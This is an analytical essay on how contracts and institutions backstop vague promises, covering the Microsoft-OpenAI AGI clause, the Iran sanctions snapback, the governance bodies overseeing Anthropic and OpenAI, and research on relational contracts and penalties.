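In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on a 2023 agreement that the companies had not disclosed. It relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder, which summarised the report, added that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

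If the report was right, the profit test protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, because OpenAI could not cut it off until the technology was valuable enough to pay OpenAI's investors in full. This made the trigger a much better proxy for what Microsoft wanted, though a worse one for intelligence. The trigger was also less precise than the $100 billion figure makes it seem, because "ability to generate" requires a forecast, and an accountant can audit only the profits a company has already made.

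The target may also have been rising. Evidence at the Musk trial showed that in early 2023 Microsoft had planned for a return of $92 billion on its investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). California Insider reports that this amount was to grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four of the 20% increases alone would take it past $190 billion. If the AGI test used the same figure, each year of delay would have raised the return needed to meet it, whatever the models could do.

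The argument continued despite the profit test. OODA Loop, summarising a press report, says that Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) describes Microsoft's reported fear that OpenAI would use one high-performing model as an excuse to declare AGI early.

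The two companies published a new arrangement on 28 October 2025. As OpenAI (2025) described it, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

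The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board could have made the declaration and left Microsoft to challenge it. Now the payments would continue until the experts agreed that AGI had been reached, so a panel that never reached a conclusion would have suited Microsoft as well as one that rejected the claim. This probably mattered more to Microsoft than a say in choosing the members. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out that how the experts would be selected had not been settled.

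The panel would still have had to apply a vague definition, but the companies had left it less to decide. They had fixed dates for Microsoft's most important rights, which limited the damage a wrong decision could do. They had also agreed on numerical limits on computing power, which would apply to Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it. An engineer with access to the hardware records could check whether a model exceeded such a limit.

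In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped both from the payment terms. Under the agreement Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI keeps paying the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, however far its technology advances, but there is now a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and none of the published terms still depends on AGI.

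The companies did not publish the percentage or the cap. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source for a rate of 20%, and Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives the cap in its title. If both figures are right and the cap covers only future payments, OpenAI will reach it after another $190 billion of revenue.

The new terms cap what OpenAI can owe, so Microsoft gave up the chance to collect for much longer if the panel was never convinced. In return, OpenAI can no longer stop paying early by reaching or announcing AGI. Microsoft's post mentions "greater predictability" as a benefit, but that can't be the whole explanation for the change, because the companies renegotiated several things at once. OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through other cloud providers.

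Dates and caps worked because the companies wanted money and access from each other and could specify how much of each. The original clause also had a public purpose, to keep an extremely powerful system out of a commercial licence. A date can't serve that purpose because it doesn't depend on what a system can do. The companies dropped the clause in negotiations that did not include the public.

### The snapback

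The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contains a better-designed answer to the same problem. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The other participants, China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the United States and the European Union, wanted the sanctions to return if Iran broke its commitments. But a new Council resolution to restore them would have needed nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked it.

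The negotiators solved this with a procedure known as the snapback, which the Council adopted in resolution 2231. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, explain the steps:

1. A participant that thinks another is not meeting its commitments refers the issue to a joint commission, which has 15 days to resolve it unless the members agree to extend the time. Further steps may follow.
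2. If the issue remains unresolved and the complaining state believes that it amounts to "significant non-performance", that state can notify the Security Council.
3. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

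The vote is on continuing sanctions relief, so any one of the five permanent members can restore the sanctions with a veto, which some diplomats called "reversing the power of the veto". Russia and China can't stop another member from doing this.

The trigger, significant non-performance by Iran, is as vague as AGI, but the parties don't have to agree that it has occurred. Under the resolution, sanctions return if one participant believes it has and the Security Council then fails to agree on continuing relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) describes the Council as having determined that Iran was in significant non-performance, but the resolution required no such finding.

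Giving so much power to the promisee makes false alarms more likely. The main restraint was Iran's statement in the agreement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments, so a state that used the snapback to enforce the deal risked destroying it.

The text set a precise timetable, but it was less clear about who could start the process and appointed no one to decide whether a notification was valid. The United States left the agreement in 2018 but tried to use the snapback two years later. It argued, in a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), that resolution 2231 had given it a fixed right that leaving the agreement could not remove. Most Council members disagreed, and the sanctions did not return.

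France, Germany and the UK, which were still participants, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, less than two months before Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put forward the required draft. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) notes that the draft had a single operative paragraph, under which the old sanctions would "remain terminated".

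The Council voted on 19 September. The United Nations record shows four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, and nine against. Guyana abstained, as did South Korea, which had put forward the draft. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council also rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the relief for six months, as UN Geneva's *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles.

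If the experts on the AGI panel had been divided, OpenAI would have kept paying, whereas division in the Council was enough to restore the sanctions. Parties that expect to disagree about whether the trigger has been met should choose the default on the assumption that anything requiring a joint decision won't happen.

The parties may still disagree about whether the default took effect. Russia and China maintain that the three European states had no valid basis for the notification, and that the sanctions ended for good when resolution 2231 expired. According to the Iranian agency Mehr News, in *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, the Russian ambassador went further and denied that anyone had activated the snapback at all. Critics also had some room to attack the procedure, because after the Europeans first referred Iran to the joint commission in January 2020, the participants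 extended the commission's time limit without setting a new one.

The people who monitor the sanctions need the Council's approval. The snapback restored a sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts to report on violations. A year later the committee had no chair and could not work, because the Council had not agreed on who should lead its committees. Diplomats told The National that Russia and China had also rejected all eight candidates whom UN officials proposed for the panel in April 2026 (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

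On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bind every UN member. That is the better reading of resolution 2231, which made the return of sanctions depend only on the earlier notification and failed vote. But if Russia and China treat the sanctions as void, Iran can keep trading with two of the world's largest arms producers, and the UN has no expert panel to report that trade.

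Outsiders also knew little about Iran's nuclear programme at the time of the veto. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025. The last known stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. On 9 September 2026, the board of the UN's nuclear agency voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*), which can't agree on a committee chair.

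The negotiators had reversed the veto so that it couldn't block the return of the sanctions, but an ordinary veto could still block the panel's renewal. The World Trade Organization has a similar gap. Its members adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it, but they need consensus to appoint appeal judges. The United States blocked the appointments, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear an appeal, so a government that loses can hold up the ruling by appealing.

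Drafters can close this gap by reversing the vote on appointments and renewals as well. Under that rule, the eight candidates for the Iran panel would have taken their seats after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting them.

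## Oversight bodies as backstops at AI companies

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic became a listed company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of its AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He named no test or date, so his promise is a good-faith duty, and Anthropic's managers will be the first to judge whether they are keeping it.

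At Anthropic and OpenAI, company leaders share the job of judging whether they have kept their good-faith promises with an oversight body. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, who can replace its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a charitable foundation has a similar role at OpenAI. Both companies back their promises with a group of people who hold formal powers, where a licensor would use a number.

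An oversight body, unlike a fixed numerical limit, can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the company was founded. To work as a backstop, it needs a stated power to stop or change something, information that doesn't depend on the managers it is checking, and an event that obliges it to act. Without such an event, its members can avoid a quarrel by doing nothing, so the company is relying on their good faith as well as its managers'.

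### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and owns a special class of company stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove directors. Under the plan described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. These were good triggers because nobody had to decide whether the trustees deserved another seat. When Anthropic listed its shares, the trust could elect four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

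Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Suppose delaying a safe model would cost Anthropic $3 billion, and releasing a dangerous one would do $30 billion of harm, of which the company would pay $6 billion. Under the rule for choosing a burden of proof, if everyone's losses count, the board should delay the model when the chance that it is dangerous is above 3/(3 + 30), or about 9%. If only the stockholders' losses count, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 6), or about 33%. At a 20% chance of danger, a stockholder therefore has a financial reason to favour release that a trustee with no shares does not have.

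The financial pressure on Anthropic could be much greater in practice. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot directly dismiss Amodei. They would have to rely on their elected directors to dismiss him, or replace those directors with others who would. The directors don't take orders from the trustees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

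The trust's four seats on the seven-member board give it a majority only when all four are filled. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would normally have decided if the board had split evenly over whether to delay a model.

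No deadline forced the trustees to fill the seat, though they may have been looking carefully for the right person. The S-1 doesn't solve this problem, because it promises the trust's directors a majority of the board's "authorized members", which counts empty seats.

The trust's information comes mostly from the company. Anthropic has to tell the trustees in advance about certain actions, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The company's scaling policy has also provided for the trustees to receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. These reports are useful, but managers oversee the tests and write up the results, so the trustees might never learn of a worrying result that was left out.

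Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust elected Narasimhan and probably Liddell, so the committee could give the trustees a second view of the company. The nominating committee is less independent. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

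Advance notice is the closest thing the trust has to a trigger. The trustees learn that something important is about to happen, but they do not have to respond. They can also act without notice, since they are free to change their directors whenever they think the mission requires it. The trust is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a slow drift away from the mission, which the trustees could correct over a year or two by choosing different directors, but a much weaker one against the release of a dangerous model within days.

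### Who can overrule the trustees

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical LessWrong post, raises the question of what happens if the trustees use their power and the stockholders object. According to the Harvard forum, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Fortune (2026) calls this a kill switch. Anthropic had said that such a change required a supermajority, but had not said how large.

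The post argues that Anthropic would lose little by publishing the percentages unless they made the trust look weak. Instead of publishing the whole agreement, the company could let an auditor read it and report an opinion. More than two years after the trust began, outsiders were still working out its rules from other documents. On 7 October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that the power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the trustees can appoint.

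The secrecy is hard to defend, since a backstop that outsiders can't read does little to reassure them. But it is weak evidence that the trust is powerless, because companies keep many agreements private out of habit or on their lawyers' advice. A company might also keep a trust's strong powers private to avoid worrying investors during a fundraising round.

When Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic said the trust acts as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. There is a fair argument for letting somebody overrule the trustees, who choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. Without an override, a group of trustees who proved incompetent could stay in control indefinitely. The designers had no earlier trust of this kind to learn from, so it made sense to keep a way to correct mistakes.

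Whether an override is safe depends on who can use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees, acting together, overrule the trust. The seven founders control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but not in the election of the trust's directors. Other employees receive Class E stock, which carries votes on only a few questions.

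This protects the trust from outside investors, who might want to remove it because it had delayed a profitable product. But the founders run the company, and they and the employees own a lot of its stock. If the trustees tried to stop a release that management and staff both wanted, they would be opposing the people who can overrule them.

Some of the new rules are far more precise than any that govern the trust's response to danger. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if the company that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row. When the transition ends, the founders' and employees' special shares disappear without compensation. This backstop works automatically, so nobody has to decide whether the founders have lost interest.

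Once those shares are gone, the trust will have the most influence over the company. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic, though he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The filing also provides for the trust's own stock to go away. The Standard reports that the directors would then still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, so the final backstop would be another good-faith duty.

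### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

A formal power can have little effect in practice, as OpenAI's non-profit board found in November 2023. The board, which controlled the company, dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

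Nobody disputed that the directors had the power to dismiss him. But they had no specific event to point to, and a general complaint about candour did not convince employees and investors. The directors had also depended on management for information about the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The Anthropic post concludes from this episode that an AI company's power structures may not match what is on paper.

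In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had examined the plan for more than a year and agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose it.

Under their terms, the foundation's safety and security committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is more direct than that of Anthropic's trustees, because the committee can stop a release without first replacing any directors. An outsider can check some of the terms much more easily than others.

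| Term | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Yes, from the company's charter |
| The chair of the safety committee does not sit on the company's board | Yes, from the two lists of directors |
| Within a year, at least two foundation directors do not sit on the company's board | Yes, it is a number and a date |
| OpenAI gives the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance | Partly, because "significant" takes judgment |
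| The committee can halt a release | The power is on paper, but outsiders rarely see how the committee uses it |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | No, because it concerns their reasons |

The easiest terms to check cover who sits on which board. The last term matters most, but it is almost impossible to verify, because a director who is thinking about the share price can always explain a release in terms of the mission, for instance by saying that people benefit from better AI.

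The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings and receive its safety information, which would have helped the directors of 2023. But the information still comes from the company, and the committee is not obliged to meet, vote or explain itself in response to any particular test result. Outsiders would see only a list of released models, so they could not tell whether the committee was active every week or approved everything.

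The foundation's independence is also doubtful. At the time of the restructuring, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Even if a second director were off the company's board, most would still serve on both. Much of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so a delay that hurts the share price also leaves the foundation less to spend on its charitable work, a conflict that Anthropic's trust does not have.

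The foundation is better protected from investors than the trust is, because its power doesn't rest on an agreement that investors can end. The weak point may be the attorneys general. If OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, a critic interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company go back to them and ask to modify the terms. They could refuse, but they are elected officials with many other duties, and they would be negotiating with a wealthy company facing a deadline.

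### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, when it was a non-profit. He later sued, arguing that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had promised to keep it a non-profit and to develop AI for the public's benefit. The promises were spread across OpenAI's founding documents, emails and conversations. No single contract specified what OpenAI would owe its donors if it changed course.

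In March 2025 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring before a trial. She thought it debatable whether the founders' communications had created a binding contract or charitable trust, but she took seriously the harm that would follow if they had. The case reached a jury in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the trial did not settle whether the founding promises were binding.

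The vagueness partly caused the delay. An inventor who is owed $50,000 by 31 January knows on 1 February whether she has a claim. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, took billions of dollars from Microsoft over the next few years, and restructured in 2025. Without a precise trigger to fix the date, the two sides could argue about which of these steps broke the promise and when Musk should have noticed.

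Naming someone who could enforce the promise would also have helped. Musk runs a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives, and most members of the public who might benefit from OpenAI's mission could not sue. The attorneys general can act for the public, and since October 2025 they have had written terms to enforce. But the terms set no automatic consequence for a breach, so an attorney general who found one would still have to negotiate or go to court.

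### Outside checkers

Trustees and directors meet a few times a month at most, and few of them could test a model themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let evaluators from outside organisations work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could watch a model during training instead of waiting for a finished report. In late October, Mowshowitz interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would admit the evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

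The evaluators would supply the independent information that the trust and the committee lack. How much they could supply depends on details such as who pays them, whether the company can remove them and whether they may speak to the trustees without asking management. They also need to know what happens after they find a problem. An evaluator who can only warn the company is in much the same position as a worried employee, though harder to dismiss.

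On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. It is easy to check whether a company has an auditor and a committee, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee already seems to meet the committee requirement. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that never appointed an auditor would risk only its reputation and the president's displeasure.

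An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. These audits take place whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so a cautious board can't delay them and an auditor doesn't have to accuse anyone to begin. But an audit may come too late, because a company can train and release several models between audits.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and AI safety has few established rules. If the standard is the company's own safety policy, the company can pass by promising less. Such an audit is therefore a poor test of whether the policy is adequate, though it is a good test of whether the company follows it.

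By December 2026, the parts of this system that were fully in place mostly determined who controlled the companies. Anthropic's trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, and OpenAI's foundation had controlled the new company for a year. The White House accord was about two months old and still depended on goodwill. The first audits under the Illinois law were more than a year away.

### Giving the body something to decide

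The missing piece is an event that obliges the body to act, and the companies could add one without inventing a new institution. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one class of stock a veto over particular actions. Anthropic could use this to give its trustees a vote on releases, but only when an evaluator raises an alarm:

> If an Embedded Evaluator reports that a model has a capability listed in Annex A and lacks a safeguard listed there, the Company shall not release the model until a majority of the Trustees in office approve. The Evaluator shall send the report to the Trustees and the Company at the same time. The Trustees shall vote within 21 days and publish their reasons. If they do not approve the release, it remains blocked.

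Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on 1 March, but an evaluator reports on 10 February that the model can help with a listed kind of cyberattack and has no working safeguard. One trustee has resigned and the other four split two to two, so the model stays unreleased. An empty seat can only make approval harder under this clause, whereas the old tie-breaking rule could give the decision to the chief executive when a seat was empty. Management therefore has good reason to press the trustees to fill the seat.

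Under the clause, an overly cautious evaluator could delay a safe model for three weeks, and divided trustees could delay it for much longer. The company will therefore want a short, specific annex and the right to fix the safeguard and ask for a new test at any time. It may also want to pay for a second evaluator, whose independent opinion would reduce false alarms.

Trustees who have to vote and publish their reasons can still approve a dangerous model because they trust the founders or fear a fall in the share price. But the public would know that an evaluator had raised an alarm, who voted to go ahead and what reasons they gave. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had to decide for themselves when to act and then explain their decision to a hostile company. Under the clause, the trustees would instead be voting on a question that Anthropic had agreed in advance to put to them.

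## How a backstop changes conduct before it is used

Anthropic's trustees might have to vote under such a clause only once in several years, but the company's staff would know about it throughout. It could make them more careful, or it could persuade them that anything short of an alarm is acceptable. Similarly, the inventor mostly wants the licensee of her lamp to be diligent in years when nobody thinks about the minimum royalty, and a badly designed minimum could make the licensee less diligent than having no minimum would.

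### When a promise is worth keeping

Companies keep many promises that no court would enforce, because they want the other side to keep dealing with them. Economists call such an understanding a relational contract. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) modeled how these contracts work when the parties also have enforceable terms. A firm and a worker can both see the worker's contribution, but neither can prove it. The firm promises a bonus for good work. It also pays a second bonus, which a court would enforce, for a measured result that is an imperfect proxy for the contribution. After a good year, the firm can save money by claiming that the work was poor. The worker will then never trust its promises again, though he may still work for the enforceable bonus.

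Let *G* be what the firm gains at once by breaking its promise, *V* its yearly profit while the worker trusts it, *F* its yearly profit with enforceable terms alone, and *r* the interest rate. The firm keeps the promise if

*G* ≤ (*V* − *F*)/*r*.

Suppose a carmaker promises to share the savings from any design ideas that its seat supplier brings it. The carmaker earns $10 million a year from the relationship while the supplier trusts it, and would earn $4 million if the supplier did only what the written contract required. At an interest rate of 10%, losing $6 million a year is as bad as losing $60 million today, so the supplier can rely on promises worth up to $60 million. Then the carmaker's lawyers write a much better contract, and its fallback improves to $9 million. Breaking a promise now costs it only $1 million a year, or $10 million in total, and the supplier would be unwise to trust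 it with more than that. (The better contract would also help while the trust lasted, but less so, because goodwill was already doing much of the work.)

In the model, a good enough proxy makes a relational contract impossible, because the firm could manage so well without the worker's trust that it would break any promise.

Better measurement instead makes larger promises credible if the enforceable terms are not worth having on their own. Suppose the carmaker and the supplier would part after a broken promise, leaving the carmaker with nothing. Promises worth up to $100 million are then credible. If better measurement of seat quality raises the value of the relationship to $11 million a year, the carmaker's fallback is still zero, so the limit rises to $110 million. In the published version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) add that a firm may profit from combining the two kinds of terms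 when it could not profit from either alone.

A relational contract also depends on how long the parties expect to deal with each other. If the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each year anyway, the effective interest rate in the model rises from 10% to about 22%, and the carmaker's original limit falls from $60 million to $27 million. The amount a party can credibly promise can fall abruptly as the interest rate rises. In Baker and colleagues' numerical example without enforceable terms, the firm can credibly promise the worker the full value of his contribution at a rate of 5%, 89% of it at 7%, and nothing at 10%.

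### Comfortable and costly backstops

A backstop is part of the fallback, and the parties can choose which of them it hurts. If a breach by the carmaker allowed the supplier to sell its designs to other carmakers, the carmaker's fallback might drop from $4 million a year to $1 million. That would raise the limit on credible promises from $60 million to $90 million. A one-off payment of $5 million for a breach would raise the limit only to $65 million, or to $62.5 million if the carmaker expected to be caught half the time. As in the penalty inequality, a payment has less effect when the decider makes mistakes.

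A backstop is less useful if it takes effect no matter who is at fault. Under the arbitration clause in the lamp negotiations, the inventor could expect $45,000 a year if the talks failed, even if she had caused the failure. Suppose she has promised to show the manufacturer her new designs during the talks. The better the result she expects from the arbitrator, the less she loses by withholding the designs. Critics on both sides made the same complaint about the Irish backstop.

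If a decider can tell who is at fault, the parties should place the burden of the backstop on that side. If it can't, they can make the backstop somewhat unpleasant for both, as the more expensive arbitration does in the lamp example.

The model assumes that trust never returns. Real companies often forgive each other because they have few alternatives, and governments have even fewer. If the supplier would trust the carmaker again after two years, breaking a promise would cost the carmaker about $10.4 million instead of $60 million. Parties that have to forgive each other therefore need a costly backstop more than the model implies.

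### What people do with a minimum or a fine

The firm and the worker in the model care only about money. People in experiments often don't behave that way. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one student in each pair 120 points and let him decide how many to give up. Every point he gave up earned his partner two. The partner could leave him free to choose or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. A purely selfish student would give up only the required minimum, or nothing if there was none.

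When the partner could impose a minimum of 5 points, the average gift was about 25 points if the partner left the student free and about 12 if the partner imposed the minimum. When the possible minimum was 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. At 20, the difference nearly disappeared because the higher floor made up for the lost generosity. Many students took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Students gave more when the experimenters had set the minimum than when their own partner had chosen it.

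Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two lower-minimum versions four times with 476 students and published the results in 2012. Many people again gave less when their partner imposed a minimum, but the loss was usually too small to make the minimum significantly counterproductive. The effect is probably real but smaller than the first study reported. It may be weaker still in a negotiated licence, because the students were strangers who met once, while a manufacturer expects a minimum royalty in an exclusive licence and has little reason to feel insulted by it.

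A fine can do more damage than a minimum. In a draft of their well-known study *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) observed 11 private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay behind when a parent was late. The contract with parents gave the opening hours but didn't specify any consequence for lateness. After four weeks, seven centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, for parents who were ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later they withdrew it without explanation.

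| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven centres that introduced the fine | 7.8 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness at the day-care centres rose over the first few weeks of the fine and stayed high after it ended. The published version (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the same pattern. The study covered few centres and had only four weeks of records from before the fine, but lateness rose substantially at six of the seven centres with a fine and at none of the four without one. At the seventh, the fine made almost no difference.

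One explanation is that the parents had felt an obligation to the teachers and now felt they were buying a service. The price was reasonable, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Another is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Before it, a parent who kept coming late might have feared losing the child's place. Afterwards the parent knew the consequence was 10 shekels. On either explanation, parents became more comfortable coming late and remained so after the fine was withdrawn. A drafter who finds that a small penalty has backfired can't count on fixing it by deleting the clause.

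Fines can work if they are drafted more carefully. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine parents for late pick-ups at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) uses full records from 11 of those centres. Late pick-ups at the 11 centres fell from 271 between January and May 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013, a drop of 42%.

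A working group that included parents and staff had spent a year designing the scheme. The town explained it to families as a matter of respect for the staff, who had children of their own to collect. Parents paid between €1 and €10 for each quarter-hour of delay, depending on income. A couple who both worked full-time on the minimum wage would pay €12 for an hour's delay, more than either of them earned in that time. The first delay of the year was free if it lasted fifteen minutes or less. The town installed radio-controlled clocks so that nobody could argue about the time. It also warned that it could exclude the children of parents who kept coming late, without saying how many delays that would take, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

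This evidence is weaker than that from the Haifa experiment because Deschamps and Pénin compared one year with another and had no comparison group of centres without a fine. Lateness rose at three of the 11 centres, and the average delay fell at first but was above its 2012 level again by May. It is also unclear whether the consultation, the explanation or the size of the fine had the most effect.

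The threat of exclusion is probably the most useful part for a drafter to copy. Parents in Haifa could treat the 10-shekel fine as the full penalty for being late. Parents in Asnières could not, because they knew the fine for one delay but not what would follow if they were repeatedly late.

### Contracts between companies

Surveys of companies have produced more favourable results than laboratory experiments. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, asked managers about their companies' outsourced information services. Managers tended to report more cooperation and trust where the contract was more detailed and customised, and both the contract's detail and the cooperation and trust were associated with greater satisfaction. Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau (2015) combined 149 studies covering about 33,000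 relationships between organisations. On average, detailed contracts were associated with trust and cooperative norms, and relationships with more of each tended to perform better and involve less opportunism.

These are mostly correlations. Companies that trust each other may spend more on a contract, and important relationships may get more attention from both lawyers and managers. A manager who is pleased with a supplier may also give it high marks for everything. The surveys are good evidence that detailed contracts and trust can coexist, but they can't show that adding a minimum would leave trust unharmed.

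Part of the difference comes from what the contracts contain. A long outsourcing contract mostly sets out who reports what to whom, how often the parties meet and how they handle a change of plan. A bare minimum specifies only what happens if the other side does badly. Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Robert Scott studied terms about process in *Braiding* (2010), an article about companies that develop new products together. Such companies can't specify the product in advance, so their enforceable terms cover the process, while the promise to cooperate on the product itself stays informal. The companies must share information about progress, take disagreements to senior managers and follow set steps if one of them wants to leave.

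As the companies exchange information, each learns how capable and reliable the other is, and replacing a partner it knows well becomes expensive. In the model's terms, the formal process raises *V* without raising *F* much. Gilson, Sabel and Scott want courts to enforce the process but be cautious about awarding large damages over the outcome, because they think such awards could drive out the informal cooperation. This is good advice for backstops too. A duty to open the books or attend a meeting can take effect early and often, because even a loyal partner has little reason to resent it.

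Merchants also behave differently at the end of a relationship. Lisa Bernstein's *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996) studies the tribunals that the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body, runs for its members. While two grain traders are on good terms, they often depart from their contract. For example, a buyer may accept a late shipment or split the difference to settle a complaint. Once the relationship has broken down, they want the arbitrators to apply the written terms strictly. Bernstein calls the flexible habits relationship-preserving norms and the strict ones end-game norms.

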